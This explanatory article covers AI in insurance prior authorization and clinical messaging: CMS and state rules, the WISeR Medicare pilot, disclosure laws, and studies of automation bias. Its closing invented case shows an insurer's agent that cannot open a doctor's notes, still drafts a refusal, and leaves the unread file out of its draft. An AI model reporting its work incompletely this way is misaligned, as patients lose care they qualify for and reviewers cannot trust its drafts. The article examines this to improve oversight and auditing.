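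"Not medically necessary" would be a poor reason for denying a request because the doctor would not know what to correct. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which wrote the rule, suggested that an insurer could cite the criteria it applied or explain how the documents failed to support the request. Most of these insurers also face deadlines, which Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* gives as 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for standard ones.

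Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits mainly to people aged 65 and over, have further duties. A plan must consider each patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. If it expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case first. The plan must give the patient a notice she can understand, with the specific reasons for the refusal and her rights of appeal. In 2024, CMS told plans that they may use algorithms to help with these decisions, but that an algorithm that relies on other patients' data instead of the patient's own record would not comply.

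Some states have similar limits in their own laws. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in their reviews, but the tool must consider the patient's own history and may not rely solely on data about groups. Washington, Texas and Arizona also bar AI alone from refusing care as medically unnecessary, according to Artificer Health. Federal law generally overrides such state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so patients' protection depends on their type of insurance as well as their state.

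These laws specify who must make the decision, but not how closely that person must review the case. A patient or her doctor can partly check the decision by comparing the specific reason given with the record, but only if that is the real reason.

### Medicare's trial of AI review

A federal trial called WISeR offers some evidence on how much human review can change. In January 2026, CMS began using private companies with AI tools in six states to review requests for certain procedures under Original Medicare, the government-run programme. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that, according to CMS, only licensed clinicians may recommend that Medicare refuse to pay.

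In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% had approval after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians left all the AI's approvals alone, they approved 58% of the rest:

(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 0.58

This is not necessarily the AI's error rate, because the software may have passed uncertain requests to clinicians without recommending a refusal. In that case, the review worked as CMS intended. Even so, anyone who refused requests because the AI had not approved them would have been wrong more than half the time, judged by the clinicians' standard. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* attributes the figures to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial.

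The companies also have a financial interest in denials. Crowell & Moring report that the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The second works only if patients appeal, which they are more likely to do if the reason they receive shows them what went wrong.

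In October, the foundation published letters from the first three months in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. According to Hanson, the letters were about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that the agency questioned. CMS had not made these problems public, so a patient with a questionable denial could not have known that it might be part of a pattern. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) take the letters as evidence that government use of automated decisions needs stronger legal limits.

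TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports on a *JAMA* study in which use of the procedures the pilot targeted fell by about 20% compared with other states. The researchers could not tell how much of that care was wasteful and how much patients needed, so an insurer's total savings cannot show whether its individual refusals were justified.

### Telling patients that AI is involved

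Outside insurance, a patient's clearest right may be to be told when she is dealing with AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to or speak with patients about their clinical information. The provider must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover appointment reminders, bills, or any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

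A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 is broader in one respect, because it requires providers to disclose that they use AI in a patient's care, not only in messages. Neither disclosure explains the care itself, so a patient who reads "AI generated this message" still does not know which test results the agent read or whether it missed one.

The exemption for reviewed messages is reasonable if a doctor actually checks them, because the doctor can then take responsibility for their content. But the patient then has no way to know that an agent wrote the first draft, or to ask whether the doctor corrected it.

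Telling patients that AI wrote a message seems to reduce their satisfaction only slightly. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people connected with one American health system. Respondents preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. When they were told that AI had written a reply, their satisfaction fell by only about 0.1 points. The replies answered invented requests, so the result may not hold for someone waiting for a real diagnosis.

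### Whether explanations improve medical decisions

The best-known test of explanations for clinicians predates today's agents. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

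| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about two of the points lost to the biased model, and they may not have helped at all (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The highlighted areas could have shown clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image. A written explanation might work better than a highlighted X-ray, but this result is a good reason not to assume that clinicians will catch a bad recommendation just because they can see its basis.

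Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received sound advice throughout and scored 84.9%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. The experiment shows that trained professionals can follow advice they had been taught to question. It doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone, because no group worked without AI.

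A language model that can identify a medical condition may still fail to help a patient who consults it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. When the language models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a web search. Those using the models often gave them too little information or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the replies.

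That experiment tested medical advice in general, not explanations of decisions, and its models are now old. It still gives hospitals the same reason as lenders to test their messages on readers, because the people who needed a model's information did not get it.

### An invented case: the refused scan

The patient, insurer and agent in this case are invented. A woman of 70 has had back pain for three months, and her doctor asks her Medicare Advantage plan to approve an MRI scan. The plan's agent gathers her records and drafts a decision:

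```
01 10:02:11 request.read     ok      scan=lower_back urgent=no
02 10:02:13 claims.search    ok      physiotherapy=3weeks
03 10:02:15 attachment.open  failed  file=doctors_notes pages=4
04 10:02:17 criteria.read    ok      treatment_required=6weeks
05 10:02:24 draft.write      ok      decision=refuse
06 10:02:25 review.request   ok      reviewer=physician
```

The draft reads, "The scan is not medically necessary because the patient has not completed six weeks of treatment." She has in fact completed seven, but she paid for the last four weeks of physiotherapy herself, so they do not appear in the plan's claims records. Her doctor's notes mention them, but the agent could not open the file.

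The first clinician who needs an explanation is the plan's reviewing physician. If she sees only the draft, she will probably approve it, because it applies the right rule to the only treatment it mentions. She needs a screen like this:

The rule requires six weeks of treatment before a scan, unless there are signs of a serious condition. The agent found three weeks of physiotherapy in the insurance claims, which do not include treatment the patient paid for herself. It did not read four pages of notes from her doctor because the file would not open. Its draft decision is to refuse the scan.

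The third line matters most because it should lead the physician to get a readable copy before she decides. The notes would then show that the patient qualifies for the scan.

Suppose the doctor's office does not resend the notes before the deadline and the physician refuses the request. The patient needs to know what would change the decision:

> We have not approved the MRI scan of your lower back. Our rules require six weeks of treatment, such as physiotherapy, before this scan. The records we could read show three weeks. We could not open the notes your doctor sent us. If you have had other treatment, including treatment you paid for yourself, please tell us or ask your doctor to send the notes again. You can also appeal.

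A complete notice would also explain how to appeal, the deadline for doing so, and how to get a faster decision if waiting could harm the patient's health. She is the person most likely to remember the four missing weeks, so the notice should mention self-paid treatment.

Her own doctor needs the exact rule, the evidence the plan counted and the name of the unreadable file. He also needs to know which symptoms would justify a scan without the full six weeks, because he may have seen one of them and not thought to mention it.

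An auditor has to find out whether this was one mistake or many. She needs the full log, the model version, the agent's draft, the final letter, and a record of who reviewed the case and which documents that person opened. A removal test, which here means rerunning the agent with readable notes, would show whether the missing file led to the draft refusal.

She should then search the logs for other refusals that followed a failed attachment. If the agent drafts a refusal whenever it cannot open a file, the plan should reopen those cases and change the agent so that it requests a new copy instead. She should also compare the drafts with the final decisions. If reviewers never change a draft, the agent may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading the records. She can find out which by giving them a few cases with known mistakes.
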